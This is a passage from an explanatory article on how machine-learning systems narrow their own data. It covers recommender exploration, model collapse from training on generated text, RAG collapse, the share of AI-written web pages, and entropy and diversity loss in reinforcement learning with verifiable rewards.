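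But the podcast result may have a simpler explanation. The shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so a person who liked a suggested show would often have returned to it through search or their library. Those later plays would count as independent choices even if the person's tastes had not changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could stop the recommendations, offer both groups the same unfamiliar podcasts and see whether their choices still differed.

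### Does the recommender learn less?

A narrower set of choices makes a recommender worse only if the missing data would have improved its predictions. An ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a system, can't easily show whether it would have. Both versions usually train on the same pool of data, and the test group is too small to change that pool much.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues solved this problem at Google by keeping the data separate. In their experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users, one group received the usual recommendations. For another group, the system explored using Thompson sampling, which ranks each video by a random draw from its range of plausible scores instead of by its best estimate.

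Suppose a familiar video has an estimated score of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.01, and a new video has a score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, the new video ranks first about 16 percent of the time. If further data confirm its score of 0.5 and shrink the standard error to 0.02, it almost never ranks first, so the system mostly explores videos whose scores are uncertain.

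The researchers trained one model on each group's data, then used both models in the same ordinary system without exploration, so any difference would come from what the models had learned. They measured each model's uncertainty by training five versions of it and checking how much the versions' predictions differed. The model trained on the exploration data was less uncertain, and its users were more satisfied, a gain that kept growing over three months.

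This is direct evidence that the usual recommendations left out informative variation. It does not show that a recommender without exploration gets worse with each round of retraining, because the experiment compared two sources of data and did not follow one system over time. The platform's measure of satisfaction also relies on predicted survey answers, so it could miss some of the same things the recommender misses.

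Another result fits exposure bias. In a related method that Su and colleagues tested, uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, which had shorter records. Its rank correlation was −0.35 with a video's age and −0.26 with its popularity. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to how active a user was.

### A larger supply of videos

Exploration can also help new videos find an audience. An ordinary test can't measure this either, because a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group is then available to the other. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 percent of users might see only the 5 percent of videos assigned to them. If those users explored the entire catalogue, they would be too few to change it noticeably.

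One group saw the usual recommendations. In the other, the system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received a set number of positive responses. The researchers counted only the responses it received after that, which kept the extra exposure from inflating the results.

| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Increase in number of videos reaching this level |
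|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

Exploration thus found future hits as well as videos with modest audiences. The gap in the seven-day results also widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploration group producing more videos that found an audience. A recommender that never tries new work may therefore lose further data if creators respond by making less new work.

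To test whether users benefit from a larger supply, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time, roughly in proportion to the drop in the number of videos able to find an audience. The link to exploration is indirect, because hiding existing videos at random is different from adding new ones. Su and colleagues also expect the benefit to level off once the supply is large enough.

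Like a seller's test prices, exploration can bring an immediate loss, because uncertain recommendations often reduce engagement at first. Su and colleagues also tested a variant of Thompson sampling that needs less computation because it estimates uncertainty only in the last layer of the neural network. In a six-week trial on 0.3 percent of traffic, positive responses to new videos rose by between 1.2 and 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age. The number of topics to which users responded positively rose by 1.25 percent, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. When the researchers divided both videos and users into experimental groups, this method raised the number of videos reaching 100 or 1,000 positive responses within a week by 5 to 6 percent, far less than reserving places for new videos did.

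## Generative models trained on generated data

Recommenders and hospital risk models distort their data by influencing people. Generative models, which produce text or images, can lose variety even if no one reacts to their output. If developers train a model only on its predecessor's output, sampling error alone can cause model collapse.

The simplest generative model is a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean and a variance. Suppose a developer starts from a curve with a variance of 1, draws 100 values from it, fits a new curve to them and then repeats the process with the new curve. The standard estimate of the variance uses the 100 values' own mean. The values lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean, so the estimate is 1 percent too low on average. After t generations, the expected variance is

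0.99ᵗ,

or about 37 percent of the original after 100 generations. With 1,000 values per generation, about 90 percent would remain.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run. It rises or falls by about 14 percent in a typical generation, and a 14 percent rise followed by a 14 percent fall leaves 98 percent of the original variance (1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98). After 100 generations, a typical run has lost more than 60 percent of its variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance converges to zero with probability one.

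The mean drifts too, because each new mean is an average of only 100 values. In the original example, the mean typically ends up about 0.8 standard deviations from its starting point after 100 generations. If several developers ran the loop separately, they would all end up with narrow curves, but centered on different values.

Fresh real data limits the damage. If it makes up a tenth of each training set and the current variance is v, the next variance is on average

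0.99 × (0.9v + 0.1),

which settles at about 91 percent of the original. With a hundredth of fresh data, it settles near 50 percent. These figures ignore the drift of the mean. Real values that lie far from a displaced mean add some spread, so the full calculation gives about 95 and 66 percent, though the curves are then centred in the wrong place.

### Why rare cases disappear first

A small fall in variance removes a large share of the extreme values. When the variance drops to 81 percent of its original level, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about a sixth less common, while those more than three away become about two-thirds less common.

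Words and facts disappear when a sample misses them, as the regional idiom did in the earlier example. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop continues, only one item eventually remains, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original share of the data. A phrase that made up 1 percent of the original text therefore has a 1 percent chance of being the one that remains.

The way developers generate data can speed up the loss of diversity. Many language models have a temperature setting, and values below 1 favour the most likely outputs. For a bell curve, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance of the output by 0.9. The loop with a tenth of fresh data then settles at about half the original variance, compared with more than 90 percent at a temperature of 1.

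Image generators can lose detail even with unlimited data and perfect training. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied diffusion models, a common type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Developers usually stop slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a trace of noise. Each round of retraining adds another trace. If a tenth of the data is fresh each time, 10 percent of the model's eventual output has one round of noise, 9 percent has two, 8.1 percent has three, and so on. Fine detail fades before coarse structure. Khelifa and colleagues prove that stopping a little later in each generation can prevent the build-up, at least when there are no other errors.

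### Language models retrained on their own text

In *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues published the first prominent demonstration of collapse in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

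Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 34. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points when the researchers kept none of the original data, but performance declined only slightly when they kept a random 10 percent of it in every generation. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, but also some sequences that the first model would never have produced.

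One condition also used five passes through the training data and the other ten, so the retained articles may not account for all of the difference between them. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and could itself have removed rare material. The loop started from a pre-trained model each time because training one from scratch was too expensive.

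*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* examines which parts of a language disappear. The experiment took two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, through ten generations of 50,000 generated passages each. For LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for about four generations on average, compared with nine for basic sentence patterns. Rare irregular verbs became regular. "Wrung" turned into "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

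The experiment tested a theory that a language becomes more regular as it passes from learner to learner, but remains expressive only if people also have to communicate with it. Training a model on its own text does not require communication, so the theory predicts that sentences with similar meanings will at first become more alike in form, and that this link between meaning and form will later break down. LLaMA-2's score on a measure of the link rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score also rose and fell when the experiment began with artificially regular text, so the removal of irregularities does not fully explain the early rise.

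A filter that kept the 70 percent of passages most useful for tasks such as answering questions held the score at 0.48. Keeping a random 70 percent made almost no difference. This supports the theory's claim that usefulness matters, although an automatic evaluator is a poor substitute for conversation. Measures other than this theory's can also improve at first. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, perplexity improved for three rounds before it became much worse.

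### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

Most of these experiments discard all or nearly all of the older data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers are more likely to keep their existing data and add to it. It found that models trained this way no longer collapsed.

In the bell-curve example, suppose the developer keeps the 100 real values and every generated batch, and fits each new curve to all of this data. The kth fit loses 1/(100k²) of the variance, which is 1 percent in the first round, 0.25 percent in the second and 0.11 percent in the third. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6 percent, however many rounds the developer runs.

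By the hundredth fit, only 1 percent of the archive is real. The loss was large at that same share when the developer discarded old batches, but here the archive keeps the early generated batches, which come from curves that were still close to the truth. Even if the developer can fit each curve to only 100 values chosen at random from the archive, the total loss is about 3 percent.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, report that Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also found that replacing data can lead to very different results from accumulating it. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that developers who keep their original human datasets can add generated data "with less fear of collapse".

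As Zhang and Chen note, Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It can fail simply because every batch is biased in the same way. If the developer in the example generates every batch at a temperature of 0.9, the variance of the archive falls to about 65 percent of its original value after 100 generations and 41 percent after 10,000, and it never stops falling. Random errors in different batches tend to cancel out, but the temperature narrows every batch.

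Zhang and Chen describe another failure, which happens before the final model is trained. Researchers with thousands of possible predictors often rank them by how strongly they relate to the outcome and keep only the top ones. If a model generated the outcomes, the ranking can change. Suppose gene A scores 0.5 and gene B scores 0.4 in real data, but A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.45 in generated data. In an archive that is one-tenth real, A averages 0.32 and B about 0.45. A researcher who can keep only one gene will discard A, the better predictor, and more data of the same mixture will make the researcher more confident in the mistake. Zhang and Chen demonstrated this kind of shift with real measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples, using outcomes that a model had repeatedly relabelled.

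### How much real data is enough

Two recent mathematical results seem to disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that one outside data point can be enough. *Physical Review Letters* has since published the work, and King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that a single point could prevent collapse "in all cases".

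The proof by Jangjoo and colleagues concerns exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and coin tosses. For a coin, the model is a probability of heads. In each round, the model generates many tosses, and the developer sets the new probability to the share that came up heads. On average, that share equals the old probability, so the probability wanders at random until it reaches 0 or 1. The model then generates only tails or only heads forever, an outcome the researchers call collapse.

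Adding one real toss in every round frees the model from these dead ends. The number of generated tosses makes no difference in the long run, because adding more of them reduces the real toss's influence but also slows the model's drift, and the two effects cancel out.

A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be very inaccurate. If the real coin is fair and the developer adds one real toss per round, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that the model's estimated probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 at a given time. With ten real tosses per round, the estimate's typical error is about 0.11, and with 100 it is about 0.035. In general, adding m real tosses per round makes the model about as accurate as one fitted once to 2m + 1 real tosses alone.

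The university's phrase "in all cases" is also broader than the paper's findings, in which the benefit of outside data depends on the model and the source of the data. The team found similar behaviour in one other type of model and hopes to test neural networks.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the model to stay close to a stable point near the human distribution. The analysis assumes that data accumulate with a fixed ratio of human to generated examples, and it allows for temperatures other than 1 and errors introduced by training.

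Marchi and colleagues argue that earlier work underestimated the necessary ratio because it used straight-line distance between distributions. Suppose one model spreads its output evenly over half of all possible outcomes and another spreads it evenly over the other half. The two models have no outcomes in common, yet the straight-line distance between their distributions is 2/√n for n outcomes, which is 1 for four outcomes but only 0.02 for 10,000. The Fisher–Rao distance, which Marchi and colleagues use instead, is the same for four outcomes as for 10,000.

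For a fair coin, with perfect training and a temperature of 1, their theorem requires more than eight human tosses for every generated one. For ten equally likely outcomes, the ratio is more than 200 to one. To make the error shrink in proportion to 1/n, they let the ratio grow faster than n to the power of 2.5, whereas growth in proportion to n had seemed sufficient under the older distance.

But the theorem shows only that these ratios are sufficient for the guarantee, not that smaller ones lead to collapse. In the coin example, the equation that Marchi and colleagues use brings the model back to the truth with any positive share of human data. The theorem shows that the older guarantee was weaker than it looked, but it doesn't establish the smallest amount of human data developers need.

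Both results can be correct because Jangjoo and colleagues ask whether a model gets permanently stuck, while Marchi and colleagues ask when it is certain to stay close to the truth. A third meaning of collapse involves no repeated loop. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* notes that Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 2025. A developer who cares about rare facts needs a higher standard than avoiding permanent failure, and one outside example per round would not be enough to meet it.

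### Collapse without retraining

A chatbot's own writing can also influence it through web search. Many chatbots look up documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) kept the models fixed and simulated what happens when those documents include articles based on the chatbot's earlier answers.

Druck and Smith started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on the video platform Twitch are. In each round, a model answered a question ten times, and the researchers had it expand one or more answers into articles. They used three designs:

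| Design | What happens to the articles | Share of questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | They replace every source after each round | 88–91% |
| Replace One | One of them replaces one original source per round | 69–98% |
| Search | One joins a growing pool, and a search tool picks the most relevant passages | 74–83% |

For questions that compare things such as products or people, Druck and Smith counted the ten answers as collapsed if they all named exactly the same items. For other questions, the two answers in every sampled pair had to be paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6 percent) ended in collapse. Between 2 and 32 percent of questions, depending on the experiment, already met the definition at the start. In a control without self-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

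After five rounds in the Twitch example, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half the answers was in all of them, while another who had appeared often was in none. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time, much as the bell curves narrow in different places.

A single self-written source was often enough to cause collapse. After one round of Replace One, 23 percent of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29 percent when every source was self-written. The models cited their own articles 39 percent of the time, other AI-written pages 9 percent and human-written pages 7 percent. They favored their own articles partly because those articles answered the questions more directly. But among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models still cited their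 own articles 38 percent of the time and the original sources 13 percent.

Druck and Smith can't say whether the models preferred their own style or their own conclusions. Their simulations also didn't include new articles by other writers, and adding some could have slowed the collapse. GPT-5.2 judged both the quality of the sources and whether answers matched. Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, which has a commercial interest in the subject because its tools track how AI systems respond to prompts. They don't claim that chatbots on the real web have already collapsed, but they estimate that 43 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 39 percent in January. It is unknown how many of those pages repeated ChatGPT's own answers.

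### How much web text is AI-written

The danger to future models depends partly on how much of the online text they train on is AI-written. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such text is for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Across the 2026 samples, the share was about 9 percent on .com sites, 5 percent on .org sites and 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

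Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, but among pages dated after its release in November 2022, 35 percent showed signs of AI writing. The Pew Research Center cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these pages are not a random sample. The AI detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, probably by mistake.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated a much higher figure, about 24 percent for August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, left out pages with very little text, and corrected for both human text that detectors wrongly flag and AI text that detectors miss. Pew counted only the pages its detector flagged. The difference in languages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

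They also found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since December 2021 came from the less connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent of pages on the most connected. A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore collect less AI text, but might also miss unusual human writing.

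A large amount of AI text on the web matters less if that text is as varied as human text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared English-language websites published from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end, about 35 percent of new sites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. On average, these sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, although similarity was low in both groups (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means identical). Months with more AI text also had more similar sites overall. The study found no significant loss of stylistic variety or factual accuracy, but it had only 33 monthly samples and could have missed a small effect. Other changes on the web may also have contributed to the link between AI text and similarity.

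### Whether frontier models have collapsed

No published study appears to show collapse in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Developers deliberately use generated data, and NVIDIA provides a framework for producing it, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). Commercial training differs from most collapse experiments because developers can keep older human text, choose what to generate and check the results. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly the first stage of training, when a model reads large amounts of web text. Later stages mostly use data that developers generate for the purpose or collect from tasks.

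Filtering may preserve quality better than variety. In the cultural-evolution experiment, the quality filter kept the link between form and meaning strong, but irregular verb forms still declined by 15 percent over ten generations, compared with 43 percent without the filter. Filtering can also speed up collapse if it selects examples in a biased way, according to a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that Zhang and Chen cite.

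Good average performance is strong evidence that a model has not reached late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data. It is weaker evidence against early collapse, which affects only rare material. A frontier model could answer common questions better than its predecessor but do worse on questions about a minor dialect or an obscure trade. To test for early collapse, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether some of their training pages were written by AI or by humans, and compare them on such subjects. Detectors of AI-written text are imperfect, so the two kinds of pages would be hard to separate, and the second training run would be very expensive at frontier scale.

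## Reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers

Developers also train language models on their own answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker scores each answer, unlike in training on unchecked generated text. For a maths problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known solution, and for a programming task it runs tests. Because the model writes the answers it trains on, its current tendencies determine what it can learn from next.

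A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answers each question several times, often eight or 16. Each answer receives a reward r, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage:

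A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare right answer more strongly.

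### Groups without a training signal

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average. The advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The training signal comes from problems where the model's eight answers include both right and wrong ones. The chance of this is 99 percent at a success rate of 0.5, 34 percent at 0.95 and 8 percent at 0.99, so training reduces its own signal as it improves the model. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. The share of problems the model got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent.

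The loss is harmless on questions the model has already solved, because there is little left to learn. But the formula gives the same 8 percent at a success rate of 0.01, where the rare right answers matter a great deal. Over 20 epochs, the model attempts such a question 160 times and has an 80 percent chance of finding the answer at least once. If training on other questions lowered the success rate to 0.001, that chance would drop to 15 percent. The danger therefore depends on whether narrowing on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones.

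### Narrowing spreads to unsolved questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning reduces the diversity of a model's answers. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, on competition maths. For comparison, they had the base model (the model before this training) answer the same questions the same number of times. They counted how many questions each solved at least once and how many different final answers each gave. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more.

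The same parameters handle every question, so training on one question can change the model's answers to others, including questions to which it has given no right answer. Those questions produce no advantage, so they would not change the model's answers on their own. Song and colleagues found that the model in training gave fewer different answers than the base model even to questions it had not yet solved, which they call the transfer of diversity degradation. The comparison is inexact because the two models may have left different questions unsolved. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a related effect, in which entropy also fell on prompts from outside the training subject, though more slowly than on prompts from within it.

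Song and colleagues tried to restore variety by rewarding answers that the model had rarely given. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Counting answers is practical in maths because the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. In its simplest form, the bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its results on test questions. The researchers suspect that the model kept returning to answers already marked wrong.

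Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus if it has appeared fewer than four times and a penalty if more than four. Another version, called Batch, penalizes answers that repeat within the same group. Both generally beat plain GRPO on test questions. Subtracting a constant found more answers during training, while Batch produced a final model with more varied answers.

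Batch also added variety mainly on unsolved questions, where the model could use it. For these questions, a group of eight answers contained 5.4 different ones on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO. On solved questions, both methods produced about 2.3. The approach requires answers that a program can easily compare, so it would not work for essays.

### Entropy traded for reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, argue that models gain performance by giving up entropy. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with 11 models from four families, entropy fell steeply at the start and then drifted towards zero. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 percent of their entropy and made 76 percent of their eventual gains. A simple formula fitted the results:

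R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The model then scores 34 percent at an entropy of 0.6 and 48 percent at 0.1. Its ceiling, at zero entropy, is 50 percent, so a developer could predict early on that further training would achieve little.

Training lowers a model's entropy when it reinforces words that were already likely, and raises it when it reinforces rare ones. Cui and colleagues found that the first effect nearly always dominates. This effect can narrow the range of methods a model uses, even when all of them work. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra in 40 percent of its attempts and with a diagram in 20 percent. Both methods get the same advantage, but training reinforces algebra twice as often because the model uses it twice as often, so algebra's lead grows.

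Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates for the words that contribute most to the fall in entropy. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it stayed more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in an open-source training framework, reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for one with 32 billion.

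A more direct remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), for example, adds a capped entropy term to the advantage. Developers can also change the limits on how far one update may move a word's probability. If the limit is 20 percent of the current probability, an update can raise a word from 50 percent to 60, but from 1 percent only to 1.2. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the limit on increases raised entropy, while removing the limit on decreases lowered it. Suitable limits can therefore keep entropy from collapsing, even without a bonus.

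Preserving entropy may help with later tasks as well as the current one. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common algorithms reduce entropy as a side effect, and that even the numerical precision of the calculations affects it. Models trained with the paper's entropy-preserving methods performed better and, more relevant to later learning, remained easier to train in new environments.

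Total entropy is a poor guide to how well training is going. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by performance. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard maths test, compared with 77 percent for the best method.

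Clip-Cov, which is meant to protect entropy, failed in one run of the same study. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and only 1 percent contained a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every attempt failed, the rewards within most groups were identical, which left the algorithm little to learn from. The paper suggests that this made the failure self-reinforcing.

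### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, to measure the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers its rate on the second to zero. Pass@1, the average success rate for a single attempt, improves from 5 to 45 percent. But pass@256 falls from almost 100 percent to 50, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

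In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This happened in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) declined.

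The base models do not seem to have succeeded through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's right answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one maths test, and for 24 of them, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. Raising the trained models' temperature until their entropy matched the base model's helped only a little, so lower entropy explains only part of their decline.

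Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not add new ones. In their experiments, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) partly supports their conclusion about RLVR. It found that training changed a model's outputs but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors.

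Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 declines but argue that there are real gains that the total doesn't show. They tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. These counts depend partly on luck, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time.

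A second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems because it compares the answers only with one another, so they gave every wrong answer a negative score instead. This makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

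Much of the damage came late in training, when pass@1 was barely improving. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Stopping early would have avoided some of this loss. Chen and colleagues also developed a method that focuses on problems with few or no successes. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 on MATH-500 was 75.6 percent, below GRPO's 77.5 percent.

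*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Right answers to these problems often don't appear in a small group of the model's answers, so training doesn't protect them. In a study of 3,000 prompts, keeping the model close to the base model on these problems preserved the rare right answers.

Other researchers dispute that the range has to shrink. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that longer training expanded the range and kept the trained model ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. Its method first gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limits, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model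 has learned. The guidance is outside data, so this result doesn't show what a model can achieve from its own attempts alone.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus between the two positions. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills that the base model already has, but it may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this description. However, those experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems, and larger models with more varied training could behave differently.

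### Template collapse

A model's answers can stay varied for each prompt but stop depending on the prompt. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse. They studied agents that write out their reasoning before they act, in tasks such as puzzles, web shopping and maths.

Suppose a model receives four equally common prompts and has two suitable lines of reasoning for each, which it uses equally often. The entropy of its reasoning is 1 bit for any one prompt and 3 bits across all prompts, because there are eight equally likely lines of reasoning. Now suppose the model starts to pick at random from all eight, whatever the prompt. The total entropy is still 3 bits, but the entropy for each prompt rises from 1 bit to 3. A developer who watched only the entropy per prompt would think that the model had become more exploratory.

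Mutual information reveals the problem. It measures how much the reasoning tells an observer about which prompt produced it:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X),

where X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, H(Z) is the total entropy and H(Z|X) is the average entropy within a prompt. In the example, it falls from 2 bits to zero.

Wang and colleagues can't calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so they use a matching test. They calculate how likely the model would be to write a piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in the batch, then check whether the likelihood is highest for the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed model would pass only 1.6 percent of the time. During training, mutual information fell before performance did, while entropy remained high. Across runs, the best version of the measure had only a moderate rank correlation with success (0.39), but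 the correlation for entropy had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.14).

Prompts whose answers all earn similar rewards help explain the collapse. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, and sometimes an entropy bonus. These terms act on every prompt in the same way, whatever the rewards. When the rewards are similar, the task provides almost no signal, so these terms control the update. An entropy bonus can then keep the reasoning varied while it becomes generic.

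To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues ranked prompts by the variance of their rewards and trained a separate model on each quarter of the ranking. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
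| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The model trained on the lowest-variance prompts had the second-highest entropy but the lowest mutual information. Its success rate was about half that of the best model.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend updating only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. With PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 percent. With GRPO, however, it lowered success by 3 percentage points on FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the agent sometimes slips. When chance largely determined the outcomes in that game, the method no longer helped, because differences in reward then reflected luck more than good decisions.

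Chen and colleagues improved pass@256 by training on groups in which every attempt had failed, which seems to contradict this advice. But they penalized those wrong answers directly, whereas the algorithms Wang and colleagues used get almost no task signal from such groups. Wang and colleagues also wanted agents to succeed more often, while Chen and colleagues wanted a model to solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts.

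### More mixed groups without better performance

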